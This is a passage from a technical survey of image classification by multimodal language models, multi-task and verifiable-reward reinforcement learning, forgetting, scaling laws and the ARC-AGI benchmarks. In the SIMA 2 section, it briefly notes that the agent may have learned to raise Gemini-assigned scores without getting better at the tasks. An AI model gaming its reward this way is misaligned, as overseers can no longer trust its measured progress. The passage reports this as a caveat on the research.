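All the ImageNet scores above depend on the labels being right. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) checked the labels of 31,250 of the 50,000 test photographs, covering 625 of the 1,000 classes. Their annotators recorded every ImageNet object they could find in each picture. The relabelling excluded most wild animals, which only experts can label reliably, but included the dog breeds.

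About 38 per cent of the photographs contained objects from more than one class, although ImageNet gives each only one label. In another 4 per cent, none of the 1,000 classes applied. In almost 10 per cent, at least one class applied but the original label was wrong. Some classes were also impossible to tell apart. For example, the pictures for "sunglass", which originally meant a lens for starting fires, show the same thing as those for "sunglasses". Kisel and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched any of the new labels, and treated pairs like this one as a single class.

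| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | Multimodal language model | 62.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal language model | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Matches images to names, like CLIP | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| EVA-02 | Supervised classifier | 90.1% | 90.0% |

The multimodal language models gained most, while EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at 90 per cent. This is probably partly because EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's labelling errors. In 1,894 photographs, the annotators found one object and disagreed with the original label. On these, GPT-4o matched the new label 38 per cent of the time and EVA-02 27 per cent.

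These figures don't show how much GPT-4o improved on the GPT-4 Turbo that Zhang and colleagues tested, because the 76.4 per cent is for an easier set with few wild animals and the earlier 60.6 per cent is for all 1,000 classes.

### Three ways to ask for an answer

Kisel and colleagues also compared three ways of asking the question. A model could describe the object in its own words, choose from four options, or choose from all 1,000 class names.

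Multiple choice made the models look much better than they were. On a sample of 625 photographs, GPT-4o scored 99.6 per cent against the original labels when the three wrong options were random, and 90.7 per cent when they were classes that EVA-02 often confused with the right one. With all 1,000 names to choose from, it scored 74.7 per cent.

When given the full list of class names, GPT-4o gave an answer that was not on it for 5 per cent of the photographs, and LLaVA-OneVision did so for 27 per cent. Earlier tests counted such answers as wrong, but Kisel and colleagues used a text encoder to match each one to the class name closest in meaning. This raised scores against the original labels from 75.4 to 76.4 per cent for GPT-4o and from 43.4 to 52.7 per cent for LLaVA-OneVision.

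They treated answers in the model's own words the same way. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL then did better without a list than with one, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who looked for the exact class name, had usually found the opposite. The results table above uses whichever of the two formats suited each model better.

GPT-4o's score also depended on how the photographs were grouped. When the researchers sent it ten at a time, it scored 76 per cent on one sample if the ten were a random mixture and 86 per cent if they all came from the same class. It tended to give a same-class group a single label, which was usually correct.

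### How much of the gap was real

GPT-4o was 13.7 points behind EVA-02 with the original labels and 7.7 points behind with the new ones, so errors in the labels accounted for about 6 points, or 44 per cent, of the gap. If answers outside the list had still counted as wrong, the original gap would have been 14.7 points, and about half of it would have been measurement error.

LLaVA-OneVision had a gap of 46.7 points with the original labels and strict marking from a list. The new labels and better format reduced the gap to 19.5 points, so more than half of the model's apparent weakness came from the testing method.

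The remaining gap depends slightly on the scoring. Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as correct for the 4 per cent of photographs with no valid label. Without those photographs, GPT-4o would score 81.6 per cent and EVA-02 would score 89.6 per cent, a gap of 8 points.

The new labels are not perfect either. In a second round, annotators looked again at the photographs where the first round had rejected the original label. They could see suggestions from GPT-4o and other sources, but not which source each came from. In about half of the cases they accepted GPT-4o's answer, either alone or with another label. Its accuracy on these photographs rose from 34 to 55 per cent. Because these photographs are less than a tenth of the total, the revised labels would add only about 2 points to its overall score, and other models' scores would change as well.

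A small test suggests that the specialist has no advantage on wild animals, where one might have been expected. Kisel and colleagues used an expert's labels for 159 pictures of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets. ImageNet's own labels were right for only 70 per cent of these pictures. Measured against the expert's labels, GPT-4o scored 84 per cent and EVA-02 81 per cent, a difference of six pictures. The largest SigLIP 2 model scored 92 per cent.

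Measurement error does not overturn the diagnosis that LLaVA lacked training data. Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA against the same labels before and after fine-tuning, and bad labels would not explain why its accuracy tracked how often names appeared in LLaVA's training data when CLIP-L's accuracy did not. The weakness is smaller than it first appeared, though. By 2026, the best multimodal language model in the comparison was only modestly behind the specialists on ordinary objects.

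### Which parts of a model matter

In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) changed one part of a multimodal model at a time to see what makes it good at naming things. They first tested 15 open models on ImageNet, flowers, pets and food. Each question had five options, with wrong answers that were hard for another CLIP-type model to rule out. Molmo averaged 68.4 per cent, while its own encoder scored 86.7 per cent. The best model, Qwen2-VL, was only 4.6 points behind its encoder.

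They then rebuilt LLaVA step by step. The last column gives the average on three tests of general questions about images.

| Model | Naming objects | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA design without caption training | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| + caption training for the projector | 57.9% | 41.2% |
| + a better language model | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| + a better vision encoder | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| + caption training for the language model too | 73.4% | 49.9% |
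| Qwen2-VL, for comparison | 87.9% | 62.4% |

The better language model helped with both kinds of task, while the better encoder and the longer reach of the caption training helped mainly with naming. A high score on general questions is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can recognise a particular flower. Two of the 15 models averaged about 48 per cent on a set of general tests, but one scored 77 per cent at naming and the other 58 per cent.

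Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of Qwen2-VL's remaining lead to the amount of training data. Qwen2-VL trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while their caption sets had between 200 and 400 million. They could not afford to test this, and Qwen2-VL also differs in design. More carefully written captions made little difference in their experiments.

### Fine distinctions and newer models

Even after training on the right classes, a multimodal model may not match the best specialist networks. Yu and colleagues compared multimodal models trained this way with networks that other researchers had designed for detailed classification.

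| Collection | Multimodal model, answering in words | Linear probe on a multimodal model's encoder | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 85.6% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Dogs | 86.5% | 90.5% | 97.3% |
| Cars | 90.6% | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| Food | 95.3% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| Aircraft | 66.2% | 78.9% | 95.4% |

Some specialist models have parts that pick out small details, such as the shape of a beak, which the usual multimodal design does not emphasise. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning brought LLaVA roughly level with its own encoder, which suggests that the encoder then limits performance.

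Making the encoder larger did not raise that limit much. Yu and colleagues tested three sizes of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. The middle size added 0.6 points on average over the smallest, and the largest added another 0.3. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, yet it did at least as well as an encoder trained on over 2 billion images from the web. The two encoders also differed in training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality, but it shows that more images alone are not enough to make an encoder better.

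In more specialised subjects, the encoder is not the main problem. For aerial pictures of aircraft, a probe on Qwen3-VL's encoder identified the right type out of 27 in 96 per cent of cases, while the full model got only 71 per cent of multiple-choice questions right. The model had the information to separate the types but had not learned which name belonged to which type, much like LLaVA on ImageNet.

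Text in the prompt can also override what the picture shows when a language model classifies it. When Yu and colleagues added a false hint to yes-or-no questions about birds, such as that the bird seemed to be a black-footed albatross, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL fell from 71 to 29 per cent. An ordinary image classifier takes no text as input, so a false hint cannot affect it.

Results for the newest models are scarce. Kisel and colleagues left out GPT-5 because of problems with OpenAI's service, and no ImageNet score for a leading model released in 2026 has turned up. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on detailed categories. Like every other model they tried, both became less accurate as the categories became narrower, and had trouble telling closely related species apart. The accuracy of the open model InternVL3 fell from 99.8 per cent when distinguishing broad groups,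 such as birds and insects, to 90.8 per cent for different genera of birds, such as albatrosses and gulls, and 61.2 per cent for species within the same genus.

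## Reinforcement learning across many tasks

AlphaZero and Dreamer trained a new network for each task, while the broadest models so far have learned mainly by prediction. Reinforcement learning may inherently produce narrow models, or its models may be narrow only because each was trained on a single task. DeepMind tested this by training agents on huge numbers of tasks at once. More recently, researchers have rewarded language models for correct answers in mathematics and then tested them on other subjects.

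### XLand, a generator of tasks

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a DeepMind simulator that creates its own tasks. Each task combines a world, a game and sometimes other players. The world sets the terrain and objects, and the game sets the goal. An agent sees the world in the first person, as pixels.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added rules that transform objects. Each rule has a condition and a list of objects that appear when the condition is met. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. If the list is empty, the objects just vanish. The generator can hide some or all of a rule from the agent. With these rules, XLand can produce more than 10⁴⁰ tasks.

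Suppose an agent's goal is to hold a purple cube. It starts with a yellow sphere, a black cube and a green pyramid, but the rules are hidden. If it brings the sphere to the pyramid and both vanish, it cannot reach the goal without the sphere. It needs to try again and remember what went wrong.

### How the Adaptive Agent learns within a few attempts

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, gets several attempts at each task, called trials, of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory, a transformer that takes in recent observations, actions and rewards. During training, AdA had one to six trials at a task before its memory was cleared and it moved to another.

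Training rewarded AdA for success on tasks whose hidden rules it could not know in advance. Gradient descent therefore favoured weights that led the agent to try out combinations of objects in the early trials and avoid those that had failed. The weights stay fixed after training, so any improvement between trials is in-context learning. The agent learns from its own experience, much as a language model learns from the examples in its prompt. When DeepMind replaced the transformer with a simpler kind of memory that had no attention mechanism, the agent could not adapt in this way.

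Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent much, so AdA also needed a curriculum, a method of choosing which tasks to practise. DeepMind tried two. One filtered out unsuitable tasks by comparing AdA's scores with those of an agent that did nothing. The other kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to fall furthest short of what it could achieve, and replaced them as AdA improved. Both worked much better than choosing tasks at random, and the archive worked best. Both also chose more complex tasks as AdA improved, although neither was designed to do so.

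### Results on unseen tasks

DeepMind tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks that were not in its training set. It improved with more trials on over 80 per cent of the tasks, with the largest gain between the first trial and the second.

People also played 30 new hand-designed tasks, and AdA improved from trial to trial at about the same rate as the human players. Comparing their scores with AdA's to judge who played better would be unfair, because the human players reported a lag in the controls. In one task that people could solve and AdA could not, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, which rarely comes up in XLand.

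The number of training tasks mattered too. DeepMind compared a pool of 200 million tasks with one of 25 billion. Agents of the same size scored higher on unseen tasks after training on the larger pool, especially on the tasks where they did worst. The larger of two networks benefited more, which suggests that large networks are more prone to overfit a small pool. Raventós and colleagues similarly found that their transformers needed more varied training tasks as they got bigger.

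AlphaTensor suggested that reinforcement learning does not need a separate network for each task, and AdA confirms this on a far larger scale. But all of AdA's tasks involve moving around and handling objects in one simulator, XLand. AdA receives its goals in XLand's own code and can respond only by acting there, so it cannot answer a question in English or identify a dog in a photograph.

### SIMA 2: starting from a pretrained model

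AdA learned from scratch, apart from some early guidance from a smaller agent trained in the same way. More recent game agents usually start from a model already trained on text and images. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a DeepMind agent built from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's multimodal language model. Lumine, a 2025 agent from ByteDance, also starts from a pretrained model.

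SIMA 2 receives the same screen image as a human player and outputs keyboard and mouse commands as text. Its developers first trained it by supervised learning, mostly on recordings of people playing, plus some of Gemini's original training data. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check success. The training covered ten environments, including the games *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*.

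Gemini's broad training on text and images was not enough for it to play these games without the extra training. Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2 per cent of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0 per cent, even after considerable work on the prompts.

SIMA 2 did much better, approaching human performance on tasks in its training environments. It could also do some tasks in games it had not been trained on. In *Minecraft*, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor SIMA 1, which was not built on a language model, managed only two kinds of task. People new to *Minecraft* succeeded at only about 19 per cent of a sample of these tasks on their first attempt.

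Some of this breadth clearly came from Gemini. SIMA 2 can follow instructions in French or Mandarin, although its game training was only in English. When told to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it went to the red one. Gemini's training data probably also included a great deal about *Minecraft*. These results do not show how much reinforcement learning added, because supervised training came first and used so many human recordings.

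In a further experiment, SIMA 2 learned only from its own experience in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game it had not trained on before. It attempted a fixed set of tasks, Gemini scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the results. At first it reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks, but eventually it passed them all. Gemini's scores served as both the reward and the measure of success, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to raise its scores without getting better at the tasks. For a separate test, Gemini chose the practice tasks as well as scoring the attempts. After this training, SIMA 2 got much further through the game than before when following human instructions.

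### Rewards from checkable answers

Language models can also learn from rewards, without being given worked solutions, if a program can check their answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In mathematics, the program compares the model's answer with the known one. In programming, it runs the model's code on a set of tests.

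The model usually writes several solutions to each problem, and the update favours those that did better than average. In symbols, training minimises

$$L(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_w(y \mid x)\big]$$

where *x* is the problem, *y* is a solution the model wrote and π is the probability it gave to that solution. *A* is the advantage, which compares the reward for *y* with the rewards for the other solutions to the same problem. In a simple version, *A* is the reward minus the average. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right one has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

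This is the guess-and-reward method from the photograph experiments, but it starts with a pretrained language model, which already gets some problems right. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct proof or program.

### The same mathematics, taught in two ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training a model on mathematics improves it at other tasks. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples with answers. Its examples were worked solutions from a larger model, after the researchers had discarded those with wrong answers. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers.

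| Average score | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (4 tests) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and facts (4 tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four individual scores average 51.0.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's mathematics, but only reinforcement learning improved all three averages. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's instruction-following score from 69.2 to 42.3 and its programming score from 29.7 to 21.9. Reinforcement learning raised them to 70.0 and 40.6. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in a survey of over 20 open models, although those models differed in many other ways.

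Some of these changes may reflect the models' style of answering more than their knowledge. When asked to write a resignation email, the fine-tuned model filled its response with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long mathematical solution. This style can make a model fail a test even if it has the knowledge to pass. The original model scored only 10.7 on a planning test, and both kinds of mathematics training raised this to over 65. This gain may also come from learning to work through a question and give a usable answer, since mathematics problems seem unlikely to have taught the model that much about planning.

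The experiment also varied both the training method and the source of the text. The fine-tuned model imitated another model's writing, while the reinforcement learning model trained on its own. The results therefore do not show that supervised learning reduces breadth regardless of the examples it uses.

### New rules, card colours and cities

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested smaller changes between training and use. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a multimodal model, on two tasks. One was a card game in which the player must make 24 from the values of four cards, and the other was navigating a city from written directions. Each task had a version with pictures and a text-only version.

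They then changed the task. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training but had to choose between left and right in the test. The prompt always included the current rule. In two other tests, the rules stayed the same but the pictures changed, from black cards to red or from New York to other cities.

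| Change after training | Before either method | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Black cards to red | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New York to other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

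The two rows for directions count individual steps, not whole routes. In every row, reinforcement learning improved performance and supervised fine-tuning reduced it. The fine-tuned model had learned so strongly to give compass directions that it almost never followed the new instruction.

Reinforcement learning also made the model better at reading the cards, although the reward depended only on the result of the game. A misread card usually leads to a wrong sum, so rewarding correct results also favored accurate card reading. Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at reading the cards. Chu and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning took up so much of each training example that the model learned too little from the few tokens that named the cards.

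Even after reinforcement learning, the model failed about 85 per cent of the time with new card values. The method also needed some supervised fine-tuning first, because the original Llama's answers rambled so much that the checking program could not find anything to reward. But after too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore the model's ability to handle a new rule.

Later work tries to get the same benefits from supervised training. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training examples to narrow the gap. It also notes that, in fairly small models, copying a stronger model's solutions can improve reasoning more than reinforcement learning does.

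### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a model loses old abilities as it learns a new task. It happens because the same weights serve many tasks, but each update is based only on the error on the current one.

A network trained on a new task can forget an old one even when it has enough weights to do both. This can happen with only two weights. Suppose the output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the old task is to turn the input (1, 1) into 4. Weights of 2 and 2 do this. The new task is to turn (1, 0) into 3. Training on it raises the first weight to 3 but doesn't change the second, because that weight's input is zero. The network now gets the new task right but gives 5 on the old one. Weights of 3 and 1 would have solved both tasks, and training on a mixture of the two would have found them.

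Mixing in old data protected LLaVA and InternVL in the image experiments, and the SIMA 2 team considered it crucial. SIMA 2 still lost some of Gemini's skill at other tasks. The figures give the change as a percentage of Gemini's original score.

| Test | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
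| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The model lost a quarter of its mathematics score in the first stage, so *SIMA 2* understates these losses by calling them minor. Still, the model kept most of its ability in all three subjects while learning to play games that Gemini could hardly play.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) investigated why reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared dozens of training runs with different settings. Among models equally skilled at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had kept much more of their old ability.

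The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had shifted the model's answers on the new task. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

where π₀ gives the original model's probability for each answer *y* and π gives the new model's. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart. It accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71 per cent in the language models. The size of the change in the weights was a much poorer guide.

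The small network had learned to recognise clothes and to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as correct. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "0" a probability of 0.1 and odd digits the remaining 0.4. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers and, in the ideal case, keeps their ratio the same, so their probabilities become 0.83 and 0.17. If the supervised labels happen to use "0" for every even digit, training pushes the probability of "0" towards 1. The divergence from the original probabilities is 0.51 for reinforcement learning and 2.30 for these labels, with the new probabilities placed first in the formula, as in the researchers' proof.

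Shenfeld and colleagues then chose supervised labels that minimized the divergence, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. To limit forgetting, a model therefore needs to learn from answers close to those it would already give, with or without rewards. A model that practises on its own does this automatically. In another test, training a model only on its own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning. The researchers do not know why a larger shift does more damage, or whether the rule holds for the largest models.

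### Whether the reward teaches anything new

Staying close to the original model may also limit what reinforcement learning can add. Yue and colleagues argue that training on checkable answers mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They measured this with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

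Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves one problem 20 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt at each problem rises from 11 to 45 per cent. But with 128 attempts at each, where one success is enough, the base model would score about 96 per cent and the trained model only 50 per cent.

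The real results followed the same pattern. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In one training run, the average score kept rising while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell, so by this measure the model was becoming more reliable on a narrower range of problems.

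Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. They also found that models trained on a stronger model's solutions could solve problems that their base models could not. Supervised learning can therefore teach a model new methods, although the experiments on forgetting show that it can weaken other skills in the process.

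One reply is that the comparison is very generous to the base model. Someone who asks a question once is more likely to get a correct answer from the trained model and, as with Veo 3, extra attempts help only if something can pick out the right answer. Yue and colleagues accept this and say they use pass@*k* to find the limits of a model's ability, not to measure its usefulness. Even a program that chose tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution, but they found the effect at numbers of attempts that researchers can run in practice.

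The results also do not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. AlphaZero started with random moves and became stronger than any human player, so rewards can produce skills that the starting network lacked. AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent was always of similar strength, whereas a language model trained on a fixed list of problems learns nothing from those it always fails. Yue and colleagues expect that more training, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might lead to new abilities.

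Choosing problems of suitable difficulty might help too, as it did for AdA. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take language models beyond what their base models can do. If so, part of the limit that Yue and colleagues found comes from the choice of training problems, which engineers can change while still using reinforcement learning.

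## The ARC-AGI tests and the case for scaling alone

The strong claim about scaling is that the present method is enough for general intelligence, and engineers only need to train larger networks on more data with more computation. Hardly anyone disputes the weaker claim that larger models tend to be more capable. Many researchers hold a position in between, that scale is necessary but the method also has to change.

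In 2020, people used "the present method" to mean next-token prediction. By 2026 it also included reinforcement learning on checkable answers, long written reasoning and software that manages what a model remembers. Each addition changed the method, so someone who counts them all as scaling is defending an easier claim than the one people made about GPT-3.

### What a scaling law predicts

The best evidence for the strong claim is how regularly a language model's loss falls as it grows. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 networks of different sizes at DeepMind and fitted the formula

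$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second and third terms are the extra loss from the network's limited size and from limited data, respectively. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later got somewhat different constants from the same data but kept the form of the equation.

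The table's last column converts the predicted loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the network gives to the correct next token.

| Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.18 | 11% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 | 14% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.81 | 16% |

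Halving the second term takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many weights. Halving the third takes about 11.9 times as many tokens. The avoidable loss falls dependably with scale, but because training computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, each halving takes about 90 times as much computation.

The formula predicts the average error on text like the training text, but not which texts the improvement comes from. The drop from 1.94 to 1.81 could reflect better guesses about common phrases, better arithmetic or small gains on everything. The result extends somewhat beyond the training data, since Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss on other collections of text fell in parallel. But those collections were also ordinary English, such as books and Wikipedia. Jones's smooth curves for Hex likewise described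 progress only at the game his agents trained on.

Even when we know how much a model has improved on each token, it can be hard to tell how much better it will do at a task. Suppose an answer is 100 tokens long and every token has to be right. If each token is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer is right 0.6 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per token, the whole answer is right 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. Loss can therefore fall smoothly while a test score jumps suddenly or stays near zero for years.

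### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Testing the strong claim requires tasks unlike those in the training data. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed such a test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because engineers can produce skill through built-in knowledge or practically unlimited practice. Deep Blue, for example, had 8,000 built-in features, and AlphaZero practiced on 44 million games of chess.

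Chollet defined intelligence instead as "skill-acquisition efficiency". Without the weights he gives to different tasks and levels of skill, the core of his formula is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\;\; \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are anything useful for a task that a system has before it starts learning. Experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the final test goes beyond what the system learned from. If two systems with the same priors become equally good at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

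Chollet's measure, unlike Legg and Hutter's, lowers a system's score for what it knew in advance. Like theirs, the full version depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly. He therefore published a practical substitute, a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1). The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and can be counted.

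Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The real grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. In this small invented example, digits stand for colours, 0 is an empty cell and slashes separate the rows.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 5 0 0 / 0 0 3 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 0 3 |
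| Second example | 0 4 0 / 0 4 0 / 0 0 2 | 0 0 0 / 0 4 0 / 0 4 2 |
| Test | 7 0 1 / 7 0 0 / 0 6 0 | ? |

The first example is consistent with a rule that every coloured cell moves to the bottom row. The second example rules this out, because one of the 4s stops on top of the other. The cells fall as if under gravity, so the answer is 0 0 0 / 7 0 0 / 7 6 1. Most people see this at once. A supervised classifier trained from random weights usually needs far more than two examples to learn a task, and the next puzzle has a different rule.

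### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Large pretrained models did badly at first. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the tests, GPT-3 scored zero on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described in early 2025 as its largest model so far, reached about 10 per cent, even though the amount of training had grown enormously over those five years.

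Scores jumped with reasoning models. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation per puzzle. OpenAI had trained this version on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model and solved 53 per cent of the puzzles at its medium setting.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. The released o3 scored about 3 per cent. ARC Prize reported that by the end of the year Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 per cent at $2.20 per puzzle, and the best entry in a contest with a tight limit on computation had reached 24 per cent at 20 cents per puzzle. The top score in July 2026 was 92.5 per cent.

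*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey published in March 2026, had contrasted these puzzles with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Language models scored over 90 per cent in many of the exam's subjects but under 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The survey cited this gap as evidence that wide knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate challenges. They may well be, but these scores are no longer evidence of it.

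### ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaced puzzles on a page with small games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the 2025 contest, calls this the first major change of format since 2019 and lists exploration, planning, memory and goal discovery among the abilities the new format requires. The player gets no instructions and has to try actions, see what changes on the screen, and work out both the rules and what counts as winning.

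The score depends on how many actions the player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for a level as

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\; \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

with the second-best of ten first-time players as the human standard. If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25 per cent and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and thinking between actions is free. A score of 30 per cent therefore does not mean that a model completed 30 per cent of the games.

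People solved all 135 environments, but OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

These are some of the official scores on games that ARC Prize does not publish, all with the standard setup.

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
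| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The first figure was the highest at the launch, though an April revision of the launch paper raised the score of another model, Opus 4.6, to 0.5 per cent. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Alberto reports the next two in a newsletter post, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and found the 7.8 per cent scandalous both because it was far below what people manage and because it was about 20 times the score of a model released three months earlier. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), had described the test as the only one of its kind that AI had not yet mastered, a claim that was hard to maintain six months later.

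### Why the same model also scored 99.9 per cent

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September scores for the model of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, sends the model's moves back to the game and controls what the model sees of its own history.

OpenAI had explained the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the system summarises a long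 history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, including reasoning that nobody outside the company can read. The rows show how much reasoning the testers allowed the model.

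| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
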